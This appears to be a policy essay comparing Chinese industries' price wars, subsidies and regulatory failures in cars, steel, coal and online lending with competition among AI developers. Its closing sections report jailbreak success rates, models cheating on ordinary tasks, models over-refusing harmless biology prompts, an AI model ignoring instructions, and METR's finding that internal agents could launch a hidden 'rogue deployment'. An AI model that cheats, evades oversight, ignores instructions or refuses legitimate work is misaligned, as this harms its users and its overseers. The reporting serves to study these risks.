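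A manufacturer can cut prices without running short of money. BYD, the largest Chinese EV maker, cut the price of its Seal sedan by 20% between late 2022 and late 2025 yet kept a higher profit margin than Tesla, according to Rhodium Group's *Why are Chinese EVs so cheap*. BYD's suppliers bore some of the strain. Chen reports that they could wait up to 270 days for payment.

Owners of new cars have reported more problems during the price war. J.D. Power's *New Energy Vehicle Quality Problems Increase in China as Growth Slows* (2025) counted 226 problems per 100 new-energy vehicles (mostly electric cars and plug-in hybrids), up from 210 in 2024, and its *New-Energy Vehicle Quality Problems in China Stall* (2026) counted 231. But nearly 70% of the 2026 problems concerned design rather than defects, and the biggest category in 2025 was infotainment, so these counts are weak evidence about safety.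 Start-up brands also improved in 2026 while the industry average got slightly worse, which makes it hard to blame them for the increase.

Recalls are more relevant to safety but harder to interpret. Carmakers in China recalled 6.8 million vehicles in 2025, 39% fewer than the year before (Internet Info Agency, 2026). About 2.7 million of them were new-energy vehicles. The fall may not mean that cars got safer, because regulators had to press companies into recalls that covered 43% of the vehicles.

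Cars from established foreign firms also had serious faults. A separate count of recalls from March 2025 to March 2026 lists software defects at Toyota and Audi as well as NIO (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Battery problems led Volvo, BYD, Mercedes-Benz and BMW to recall more than 950,000 electric cars.

The largest recent recall is the clearest evidence that cheap newcomers are not the main problem. In August 2026, Tesla and eight other makers recalled about 4.27 million electric cars in China over the safety of their door handles. Tesla recalled just under 3 million of these, or about 70%, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tesla, eight carmakers recall 4.27 million EVs in mainland China*. Xiaomi recalled about 390,000 and Leapmotor about 371,000. Many electric cars have handles that sit flush with the door, a fashionable design that makers copied before regulators had written rules for it.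 Rescuers may be unable to open the doors after a crash. Bystanders could not free a Xiaomi driver from a burning car in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025).

Chinese cars have done very well in crash tests. Euro NCAP (2026) tested three of them under tougher rules in September 2026, and the AION UT, Geely E2 and Leapmotor B05 all earned the maximum five stars. The European Cupra Raval earned five stars only with an optional safety package. InsideEVs reports that an earlier Leapmotor model was the safest of 23 new cars in one round of tests, and that Chinese cars used to be notorious for terrible ratings.

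Leapmotor's finances look fragile. Chen reports that its unpaid bills and IOUs to suppliers equaled 59% of its revenue, compared with 31% at BYD. Its cars still protect passengers well in a collision, probably because European buyers can look up the star rating. But it had to recall hundreds of thousands of cars over their door handles. Competition seems to have improved the kinds of safety that buyers could compare much more than other kinds. The crash ratings also exclude the many Chinese brands that never sell cars in Europe, and these could be worse.

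A manufacturer's failure can itself create a safety problem. Neta, which sold cars at a loss to win customers, went bankrupt with debts of 26 billion yuan after local investment funds stopped supporting it. Chen cites a news headline that describes 400,000 Neta owners as victims. Their cars still need repairs and software updates, and a bankrupt company has little money for them.

Driver-assistance systems became a national concern in China on March 29, 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, killing three students. The car had been using a system that can steer and change speed but requires the driver to stay alert. In April, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met with about 60 carmaker representatives and restricted the testing of such systems on the public, according to newmobility.news' *China drastically tightens screws on autonomous driving*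 (2025). The ministry also told carmakers not to advertise these systems as "autonomous driving" and to test software updates rigorously before release, according to Caixin Global's *State reins in autonomous driving hype after deadly crash* (2025).

Binding technical rules took longer. The government had a draft ready in September 2025 that would require cars to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. It issued the final standard in July 2026, to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Carmakers sold 7.8 million cars with assisted driving in the first seven months of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China drafts rule to disable assisted driving systems for inattentive drivers* (2025). At that pace, they would sell more than 20 million in the 21 months between the crash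 and the date the standard takes effect.

The delay had little to do with the number of carmakers, since one standard applies to all of them. The state-owned carmaker Dongfeng and the technology company Huawei helped draft the standard, according to The Star's *China drafts rules for driver assistance systems to boost safety* (2025). Their knowledge was surely useful, but taking part also gave them a chance to shape rules they would have to follow.

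Xiaomi was one of the world's largest phone makers before it began selling cars, so a lack of money probably didn't cause the crash. Competition to offer impressive features may have contributed, because it gave every carmaker a reason to release and advertise them quickly. The regulator's restrictions on advertising suggest it saw this danger too.

### Steel

Chinese steelmakers also receive unusually large subsidies. In 2024 the median Chinese steelmaker received 15 times as much, relative to its assets, as the median steelmaker elsewhere, according to the OECD (2026). More heavily subsidized companies have gained market share from financially stronger rivals. Many of the OECD's member governments have an interest in these findings because they are trying to protect their own steelmakers from Chinese exports, but China's surplus is not in serious dispute. By 2016 it had reached about 300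 million tonnes a year, roughly three times Japan's total output, according to Fortune (2016).

Most of the concern about dangerous steel involved producers outside the official industry. They melted scrap in electric induction furnaces of a kind that gives operators little control over the steel's chemical composition. In 1999, the government listed this type of steel for elimination. By 2016, the furnaces could make an estimated 80 to 120 million tonnes a year and made 30 to 50 million, according to Tan (2017).

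Most of the steel became reinforcing bars for buildings, where its poor ability to bear weight raised safety concerns, according to Caixin Global's *China Sets June Deadline to Stamp out Shoddy Steel Manufacturers* (2017). Some sellers allegedly attached forged labels from reputable mills, so a builder could use the steel without knowing where it came from. Neither Tan nor Caixin Global gives test results or a count of damaged buildings, so the extent of the harm is hard to judge. Recycling Today's *Smudged view of substandard steel* objects that the crackdown treated all such mills as suspect, though only some may have been questionable. Large legal mills stood to gain from the closures whether or not the banned steel was dangerous.

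Price pressure explains little in this case, because the illegal mills did best when steel was expensive. Production of their substandard steel temporarily stopped in February 2016, when demand was weak and better steel had become cheap. It rose rapidly in July, after the government's campaign to cut legal capacity had raised prices, according to an industry adviser cited by Caixin Global. The campaign was meant to reduce overcapacity, but it made unsafe production more profitable because officials reduced the supply of legal steel before they shut the illegal furnaces.

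It is also unclear whether subsidies created these mills. Tan reports that they tended to avoid issuing invoices and employed few permanent staff, which would have made it hard to apply for public money. They also had little need for it, since they could make 100,000 to 500,000 yuan a day, according to China Policy's *Resurgence of substandard steel*.

Illegal steel producers needed officials to leave them alone. Inspectors caught the Huada steel company making illegal steel in Jiangsu province, then found another 63 unqualified producers in ten of the province's cities. Together these 63 could make 12.3 million tonnes a year, according to *Two steel producers punished for violating capacity cut rules* (2016) from China's State Council. The council held 111 Jiangsu officials accountable for failures such as poor monitoring. China Daily's *Sign of resolve for reform* (2016) blamed the "connivance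 and even encouragement" of local governments. Local officials can therefore help unsafe firms survive without giving them money, by tolerating what the national government has banned.

The furnaces were easy to hide. Some operators took their equipment apart before an inspection and reassembled it afterward. Others worked at night or on smoggy days, when their smoke attracted less attention.

The crackdown succeeded partly because the government targeted what every furnace needed. In January 2017 it banned the sale of scrap to the illegal mills, and in February it told banks not to lend to them, according to Tan (2017), in *Timeline*. Some local officials threatened to cut off the mills' power and water. By late April the authorities had closed more than 500 mills, according to SMM's *CISA* (2017), and by July they claimed to have shut 140 million tonnes of annual capacity. Output fell by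 only around 50 million tonnes, according to market participants cited in Fastmarkets' *2017 REVIEW* (2017), because many furnaces had been running well below capacity.

Enforcement also made cheating more profitable. Rebar prices rose by about 38% in a year, and the profits of medium and large mills increased sevenfold in 2017, according to Engineering News' *China aims to meet 2020 target for steel capacity cuts this year*. Some closed mills reopened. An induction furnace requires only moderate amounts of money and land, and in May 2018 the government sent inspectors to 21 provinces, according to Argus' *China starts new checks on excess steel capacity* (2018).

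The general glut of steel has returned. The world's excess steelmaking capacity could pass 700 million tonnes by the end of 2026, according to *Global steel excess capacity could exceed 700 million tonnes* (Silva, 2026). About 56% of China's major steel companies lost money in September, according to China Iron and Steel Association figures reported in Sputnik's *媒体：中国逾半数大型钢企9月陷入亏损* (2026).

So far, there is little sign that these losses have brought back large-scale production of dangerous steel. The OECD's report covers capacity, subsidies and trade but not safety, so it could easily miss a gradual decline in quality. Mills may also cope better than in the last slump. Traders and mill employees told S&P Global in August 2026 that Chinese steelmakers had stronger finances than in 2016 and 2017 and could switch from reinforcing bars to more profitable products.

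### The campaign against involution

Since 2025, the central government has campaigned against involution in all three industries. It revised the Anti-Unfair Competition Law in June 2025 and promised to tackle destructive competition in its plan for 2026–2030. Chen argues that the campaign conflicts with the government's other goals, because officials still face growth targets and the government still subsidizes purchases of electric cars. The September 2025 plan for steel, for example, calls for mills to reduce capacity and output but also sets a target of about 4% annual growth in the industry's value added, according to S&P Global China Ratings (2025), in *稳增长工作方案出台，钢铁行业会好转吗？*.

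Voluntary restraint has not worked well. *Chinese steel cuts raise hopes for Korean steelmakers* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the steel association urged about 45 mills to match their production to orders and profits. According to Sputnik, some mills then increased output as soon as prices recovered, hoping their rivals would make the cuts. Each mill would benefit from less steel on the market but would prefer others to produce less. A promise among AI developers to delay a risky release could fail for the same reason.

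Chen's account of food delivery somewhat supports the idea that a few firms are easier to oversee. Alibaba and JD.com started a price war with Meituan, and officials could deal directly with the executives of all three companies. There are more carmakers, and many have local government backing. They agreed in 2023 not to disrupt the market with abnormal prices, but few took the rule seriously as competition intensified. Local backing may matter as much as the number of carmakers. AlixPartners expects consolidation to be slow because local governments may keep supporting brands that can't survive on their own, according to The Standard's *Only 15 electric vehicle brands in China will survive by 2030*.

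Some economists think the campaign has the wrong target. Li Wei, in CKGSB Knowledge's *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem* (2026), argues that weak consumer demand is a deeper problem than overcapacity. If so, closing some firms might not leave the rest with much more money to spend on safety.

The campaign is also mostly about prices and output. In cars, new rules on driver assistance and door handles address safety more directly than ending the price war would. A regulator worried about AI developers could likewise set safety requirements without first deciding how many developers there should be.

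### How AI differs

The kind of corner-cutting seen in solar only partly applies to AI, because copying a model costs almost nothing. A panel maker that uses thinner glass saves money on every panel, while an AI developer that skips a safety test saves money only once.

Other AI safeguards, such as a filter that checks each answer for dangerous content, cost money with every use. Suppose a developer has the 3.2% profit margin of China's car industry in 2026, and a filter accounts for 5% of its costs. Switching the filter off would cut its costs on 100 yuan of revenue from 96.8 to about 92 yuan, raising its margin to about 8%, at least until a scandal drove customers away. A price war could therefore weaken these safeguards even at a large developer.

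Software is easy to copy, which also makes some faults easier to repair. In 2025, carmakers fixed about 1.8 million vehicles in China through 13 recalls that required only remote software updates. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can likewise update it for all users at once. It can't update downloaded copies of an open-weight model, which in this respect resemble Neta's cars after the bankruptcy.

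Defects are also harder to detect in AI models than in solar panels or cars. Kiwa PVEL can fire a ball of ice at a panel and check whether the glass breaks, and Euro NCAP can crash competing cars under the same conditions. Yet ordinary certification misses faults in solar panels, and millions of cars had door handles that regulators later judged unsafe. Tests of AI models are even less conclusive, so a public rating based on them could encourage developers to compete on the wrong things.

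A small developer that retrains an open-weight model can be as hard to find as an illegal steel mill, since it may need only a few rented chips. The steel crackdown suggests that regulators could work through suppliers, such as by asking cloud companies to refuse service to developers that break the rules. That approach would miss developers who train models on their own machines. It would also conflict with the aims of cities that issue vouchers to attract customers to their data centers.

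The most important difference between these industries and AI may be who gets hurt. A cracked solar panel mainly costs its owner money. A badly designed car can kill other road users, but it also endangers the buyer and passengers, so the buyer has good reason to check crash-test results. Substandard steel is a closer comparison to AI because the builder who saves money on reinforcing bars may never live in the building. A dangerous AI model may harm people who have never used it, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with its help. Customers planning such an attack may prefer a model without safeguards because it would be more useful to them.

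## Regulators facing thousands of small firms in coal and online lending

Steel inspectors had to find many hidden mills and deal with local officials who tolerated them. These problems are easier to separate in two other Chinese industries. In coal mining, the government counted deaths, changed who did the inspecting and closed most of the small mines. In peer-to-peer lending, thousands of firms appeared within a few years, and local offices had to supervise them with little preparation.

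### How much closing small mines helped

China had tens of thousands of coal mines in the 1990s, most of them small. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) reports that township and village mines produced about 35% of the country's coal in 2003, the 94 most important state mines produced 48%, and smaller state mines produced the rest. Small mines accounted for a far larger share of deaths than of output. In the early 2000s, a national work safety official said they caused over 70% of that year's deaths, according to International Coal News.

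The official death rate for all mines was about 4 per million tonnes of coal in 2003. If small mines had 70% of the deaths and 35% of the output, their rate was about 8, compared with just under 2 at other mines. The estimate is rough because the two shares may come from different years and be based on different definitions of small mines. Poor equipment was probably one reason for the gap. Jia and Nie cite a finding that 40% of coal mines had no system for draining explosive gas.

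By 2020 China had fewer than 5,000 coal mines of any size. Shanxi, the main coal province, forced many of its mines to merge in 2009. According to China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labor rights group, provincial officials wanted to make mines safer, waste less coal, and stop local officials from profiting from private mines. The group doubted that state ownership alone would be enough.

The official death rate fell from nearly 5 per million tonnes in 2002 to less than 0.1 in 2020, a drop of about 98%. Closing small mines explains only part of this. If all the small mines had closed in 2003 and the other mines had produced the same coal at their own death rate, the national rate would have fallen from about 4 to just under 2. Most of the remaining drop must have come from changes at the mines that stayed open, or from changes in reporting. (Having fewer mines may also have helped indirectly,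 by giving inspectors more time for each one.)

Better equipment accounts for some of the improvement. The National Mine Safety Administration says automation is moving workers out of dangerous jobs, according to Xinhua (2025). But machines can also lower deaths per tonne without making any miner safer. If each miner produces three times as much coal and faces the same yearly risk of dying, deaths per tonne fall by two-thirds.

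### Deaths that officials hid

Some of the decline may be due to unreported accidents. When a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County in July 2001, local officials helped the mine's owner hide the accident. Jia and Nie report that the county's head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

In 2004, the central government began giving each province yearly ceilings for several kinds of accidental death. Officials could be denied promotion if their province exceeded a ceiling. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. If officials had reported honestly, totals slightly above a ceiling should have been about as common as totals slightly below it. Instead, the number of totals dropped sharply just above the ceiling, which suggests that officials were adjusting the figures.

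Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell more in provinces that tied promotions to safety. Officials there may have made workplaces safer, hidden more deaths, or both. But manipulation is unlikely to explain most of the long decline in coal deaths. If mines were still as deadly per tonne as in 2002, officials would have had to hide about 49 of every 50 deaths by 2020. It is much easier to hide the few deaths that would put a province over its ceiling.

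Targets can also lead officials to do only as well as their rivals. *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy* (Shi and Xi, 2016) found that cities tended to have more deaths from mine disasters when other cities in the same province did. It found no such link between neighboring cities in different provinces. Since superiors compare mayors within a province, a mayor probably has less to fear from a bad safety record if the others have bad records too.

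### When the inspector shares the profits

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from the large state mines. In March 1998, the central government handed these mines to the provinces, along with the tax revenue from them and the job of inspecting them for safety. The provincial governments then earned more when the mines produced more, and they decided whether a mine was too dangerous to operate. In February 2001, a new national agency took over the inspections, but the provinces kept managing the mines.

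Jia and Nie explain the danger with a formal model. A mine can produce coal safely, or it can use a cheaper method that sometimes causes an accident. The mine needs the local government's permission to use the cheaper method, and it pays a bribe to get it. Leaving out the cost of arranging the deal, officials agree if:

extra local tax revenue + bribe > chance of an accident that comes to light × what officials would lose

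Officials gain more from colluding with mines when local governments keep a larger share of the taxes, and they risk more when newspapers expose accidents. Officials and mine managers also have to trust each other, because neither can ask a court to enforce a bribe.

To test the model, Jia and Nie collected data on the large state mines in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. Deaths per million tonnes were higher in 1998–2000, when the provinces inspected the mines, than in the years before and after. The increase was about half the average rate of roughly 2.5. Higher output does not seem to explain it, since death rates tended to be lower where production was higher. But inspection changed in every province at the same time, so something else about those three years could have made mines more dangerous.

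Jia and Nie also compared provinces. In each province, one vice governor was responsible for industrial safety, and about 43% of these vice governors were born in the province they served. Natives probably had more local connections, which would make corrupt deals easier to arrange. While the provinces inspected the mines, those with a native in charge of safety had about 4 more deaths per million tonnes of coal than the others, which is more than the period's average rate of 3.3. The difference was not significant before 1998 or after 2001.

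This pattern is hard to explain without some kind of collusion. Native officials might have cared more about local miners or found it easier to hide deaths, but either would have made their provinces look safer. The size of the effect is less certain because the sample had only 22 provinces and the results were barely significant under a more cautious statistical method. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), keeps both findings but describes the link between decentralization and deaths as a correlation.

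The study leaves out the thousands of small mines. Death rates rose at a limited number of large, well-known mines, so officials can fail to keep firms safe even when there are few enough of them to inspect.

### A large mine that regulators already knew about

On May 22, 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed at least 82 people. It was China's deadliest coal accident since 2009, according to Dialogue Earth's *Deadly mine explosion in China linked to rising coal production*. The mine could produce 1.2 million tonnes a year, and the national regulator had put it on a list of disaster-prone mines in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). The private company that owned it had more than 4,000 employees.

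After a coal mine blast in China, rescuers found that 247 people had gone underground, although official records showed 124. More than 100 of the 247 lacked the electronic cards that track miners' locations, according to Caixin Global's *China Mine Blast Exposes Illegal Labor, Untaxed Coal Trade* (2026). The company allegedly kept two sets of maps and monitoring systems, one for regulators and one for the mining it actually did, according to Yang and Zhu's *Weak safety may have led to mine blast* (2026). Regulators closed 510 hidden work areas across the country in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China's Coal Sector* (2026).

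The county's Communist Party chief had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion and is now under investigation for corruption, according to Caixin Global's *Local Party Chief Investigated After Deadly Chinese Coal Mine Blast* (2026). Global Times reported in June 2026 that the authorities were also investigating the head of the county's safety enforcement team. In July they opened a corruption investigation into the director of the national mine safety agency's Shanxi bureau, according to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026).

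An investigation doesn't prove that any of these officials took money from this mine. But if the suspicions are right, moving inspections from local to national officials reduces the risk of collusion without removing it. Consolidation also doesn't ensure that mine operators are honest, since Liushenyu was large enough to survive the closures and its operators still hid much of the work there.

### Registering lenders without supervising them

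Peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms are websites that match savers with people and small businesses that want loans. They began to flourish in China in 2011, when the government was encouraging new financial technology. By late 2015 there were more than 3,300, according to Caixin Global's *The Fall of Peer-to-Peer Lending in China* (2018). Ding, Kavuri and Milne (2020), in *Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending*, report that lending grew 60-fold between 2013 and 2017 and that the industry was effectively unregulated until 2015.

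Many online lending platforms were dishonest, and one, Ezubao, was a 50-billion-yuan fraud. *Crime and crisis in China's P2P online lending market* (Huang and Pontell, 2022) concludes that fraud was a main cause of the industry's collapse.

The government responded by splitting the work between the national banking regulator, which wrote the rules, and local governments, which had to register the platforms and deal with the ones that failed. Local finance bureaus then passed much of this work to district offices, which relied on the platforms for data. An official at a branch of the banking regulator called the task "a mission impossible" because there were so many platforms, according to *In China, P2P insiders say regulatory shortcomings have choked industry*.

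Officials could learn from registration that a platform existed, but checking whether its loans were real required tracing the money from savers to borrowers and back. A fraudulent platform could invent borrowers and send their details to an official who had no other records to check them against. Under the national rules of 2016, registration was explicitly not an endorsement of a platform's soundness.

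Officials also had little reason to finish registering platforms. If they registered one that later collapsed, angry savers could blame them, whereas delaying was much less risky for them. The government told all platforms to register by the end of June 2018. Around that time, more than a tenth of those still operating turned out to have serious problems, and most platforms never completed registration.

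Closer supervision seemed to help. *Monitoring Fintech Firms* measures how closely officials watched an online lending platform by its driving distance from the local regulator's office. For every 10% increase in distance, a platform was 10.2% more likely to collapse. Dishonest founders might prefer offices far from the regulator, so the study also uses two outside events to test whether monitoring was the cause.

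This result makes a shortage of inspectors look more important than it did in the Gujarat experiment, where doubling inspections barely improved compliance. One possible reason is that the Gujarat regulator already knew its plants and often let violations pass, while Chinese finance offices knew very little about the platforms and could learn a lot from a first visit.

The division of work also meant that even honest city officials could treat supervision as a low priority. Guo (2017) points out in *Regulation of P2P Lending* that platforms clustered in a few provinces but could easily do business anywhere in the country. A city could therefore collect a platform's taxes while most of the people who lost money lived elsewhere.

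By the end of 2020, China's whole peer-to-peer lending industry was gone. *The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China* blames failures by both central and local regulators more than the failure of the business itself. Fraud and bad regulation can both explain the collapse, since fraud flourished where nobody checked. Closing the industry also shut down any honest platforms that remained. Regulators who can't tell good firms from bad ones may have to choose between tolerating and banning them all.

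### Which problem a subsidy race makes worse

A shortage of inspectors and a conflict of interest need different remedies, and a conflict of interest can cancel out the benefit of more inspections. In the earlier example of 20 inspections for 100 AI developers, a rich developer does its $2 million of safety work because it would expect to pay $3 million in fines for skipping it. If local officials report only a quarter of the violations they find, the expected fine drops to $750,000. Doubling the number of inspections raises it to only $1.5 million, so the developer still saves money by skipping the work. The regulator would have to inspect 54 of the 100 developers before complying was cheaper.

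A subsidy race worsens the shortage of inspectors only to the extent that it adds developers. Any developers that vouchers add would mostly be small firms that retrain open-weight models. Regulators would find these firms the hardest to track, much as they did small lending platforms.

A city has a conflict of interest even when it attracts an existing developer from elsewhere, because it then has new jobs, tax revenue and perhaps an investment to protect. A race between cities therefore worsens the conflict directly, whether or not it produces new developers. The risk of losing developers to a rival city also gives even an honest inspector a reason to be lenient.

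How serious the conflict becomes depends on the kind of subsidy. If a developer fails a safety test, a city that paid part of the developer's computing bill loses little, but a city whose investment fund owns a fifth of the developer could lose a great deal. The second city would also gain from an early release, as a province gained from extra coal. Some of the usual restraints on officials would also be weaker than in mining. A mine explosion kills people in the county that allowed it, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack could live anywhere, and investigators might never learn which model the attackers used.

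Local subsidies do much less damage if the government paying them doesn't also inspect the firms. China's AI developers file their public services through provincial offices of the national internet regulator, so a city that subsidizes a developer doesn't have the final say on whether the developer can offer a chatbot to the public. This arrangement is closer to the oversight of coal mining after 2001 than in 1998. It would offer less protection if the provincial office relied on the city for information about the developer, as finance bureaus relied on the lending platforms for information.

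## Do smaller and poorer AI developers do less safety work?

If a regulator can't inspect every AI developer, ratings of well-known developers offer little support for starting with the poorest on the assumption that they cut safety work first. Some very rich companies score badly, and some much smaller ones score as well or better. But the ratings leave out almost every developer that a compute voucher could have helped to create, and money may affect safety work more among those.

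Some raters grade what a company publishes, such as its safety policies and test reports, while others test how its models behave. The two methods can lead to quite different conclusions about the same company.

### What companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area grades on the American grade-point scale, where 4 is an A, 2 is a C and a score near 0 is an F.

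The "current harms" area comes closest to measuring how models behave. In the table, "closed" means outsiders can use a company's leading models only through a service the company controls.

| Developer | Country of owner | Main sources of money | Leading models | Overall score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Investors and AI sales | Closed | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | US | Investors and AI sales | Closed | 2.28 (C) | C |
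| Google DeepMind | US | Google's profits | Closed | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | US | Advertising profits | Mixed | 1.32 (D+) | D- |
| Z.ai | China | Investors, including city funds | Open-weight | 0.88 (D-) | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Profits from shopping and cloud computing | Mixed | 0.87 (D-) | C- |
| xAI | US | Elon Musk's companies and investors | Closed | 0.65 (F) | F |
| DeepSeek | China | Mainly its founder's hedge fund | Open-weight | 0.47 (F) | D- |
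| Mistral | France | Investors, including a state bank | Mixed | 0.33 (F) | F |

At least one other Chinese company here probably has public support, as Z.ai does. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers cover heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute.

Wealth does not explain the scores well. Alibaba's yearly profits are many times Z.ai's revenue, yet their scores are almost identical. Anthropic outscores Google and Meta, which were very profitable before Anthropic existed. Nationality explains the scores somewhat better, since the five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the best and worst American companies are 2 points apart, about twice the gap between the two countries' averages, and a French company scored lowest.

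The overall scores mostly reflect documents and procedures. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published safety framework, a document explaining which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Both also got an F for risk assessment, but they scored one point higher than Meta on current harms. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it.

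The choice of indicators also affects the scores. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A careful developer could decline to do either. The "current harms" category doesn't test behavior alone, since only four of its nine indicators are safety benchmarks. The others include privacy, watermarks and military work.

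Changes in grades over time don't track wealth any better. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), already showed a wide gap between the top three companies and the rest, including Meta. Six months later Meta had risen from D to D+, while xAI had fallen from D to F. xAI's fall is hard to attribute to a lack of money. It may be partly due to changes in the evidence, because xAI stopped answering the survey and the institute added indicators for military work and serious incidents.

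Transparency scores cover a few smaller companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their models. The average was 40 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney each got 14, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Midjourney is a small company that makes image generators, while xAI is one of the world's biggest spenders on compute.

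Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Two of them, Writer and AI21 Labs, are far smaller than Google or Amazon, which also submitted reports. The researchers had to prepare the reports for six others, including Anthropic and Alibaba.

A company's customers seem to matter more than its size. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four developers that sell only to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they build their models. A bank can refuse to buy an AI system until the seller answers its questions, while a teenager using a free chatbot is unlikely to demand answers. But there are only four such developers, so one or two unusually open ones could account for much of the difference.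 The index also covers topics like environmental impact, so a high score does not show that a model is safe.

### Which promises developers kept

Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish policies on severe AI risks, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 have published one, including Magic, a small start-up that works on AI for programming. Z.ai made the same promise and hasn't kept it, though it has far more money than most start-ups. Writing a policy is cheap compared with training a model, so a developer's failure to publish one probably reflects its priorities more than its budget.

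Following a policy can be much more expensive. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Their retreat is better evidence for the racing argument than for the argument about thin resources, since none of the four was short of money for safety work. (They also had more to retreat from, because a developer that never promised to pause can't break its promise.)

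### Rich American developers with weak safeguards

Tests of closed American models allow a nearly fair comparison, because the developers share a country, a release method and roughly the same level of technology. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to "jailbreak" four such models, or reliably get around their safeguards, and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for under $300.

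Google could have afforded better protection. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard also consists entirely of defenses that other developers already use, so the companies with weaker protection didn't have to invent anything. They seem to have either given the problem a lower priority or judged that stronger safeguards would annoy too many users.

The security company Gray Swan found a similar pattern in newer models. Its Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, including two that came out a day apart in November 2026:

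| Test | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got help with chemical weapons | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Attacks that got help with biological weapons | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary tasks on which the model cheated | 0.8% | 8.0% |

In a contest that Gray Swan ran the same month, thousands of people tried to break 24 models. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). If each attempt had an independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would break Terra about 3% of the time and Nemotron about 70% of the time. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, but it makes most of its money from chips, so a reputation for weak safeguards may do little harm to its business.

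Strong safeguards can also drive away customers, which a struggling developer might be less willing to accept. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. One of Anthropic's models answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts until early November, when the figure rose to about 57%. Researchers whose harmless questions are refused may move to a rival that answers them. A large company can survive losing some of these customers, but a start-up with 50 customers might not want to lose any.

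SecureBio's results also show why a single test can mislead. The same model may respond differently to the same prompt on different days, so a developer that looked careless in July could look careful by November, or the reverse.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute tested, although some were much harder to exploit than others. Wealth also creates dangers that small developers don't have to manage. For its first Frontier Risk Report, the evaluator METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A start-up that retrains a modest model for the tourism industry has much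 less to guard against, so it could do far less safety work than Google and still do enough.

### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Comparisons within China suggest the same pattern, though there are fewer of them. In 2025, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, tested models from 15 developers around the world. It published a risk index for each of four kinds of danger, combining what each model could do with how well its safeguards worked.

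*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the risk indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early and then declined for models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply over the same year. Tencent is much richer than MiniMax, which loses money.

Weak safeguards were common across the group. One Concordia AI test gave higher scores to models that resisted more of its 31 jailbreak methods. Only 40% of models scored above 80, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. On one set of dangerous biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time. Most of the developers in this sample were large or well-funded, so lack of money can't explain failures this widespread.

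Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gives more support to the worry about poorer developers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor, and they chose the attacks. But the security firm Irregular also found reasons for concern. GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage cyberattack simulations at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

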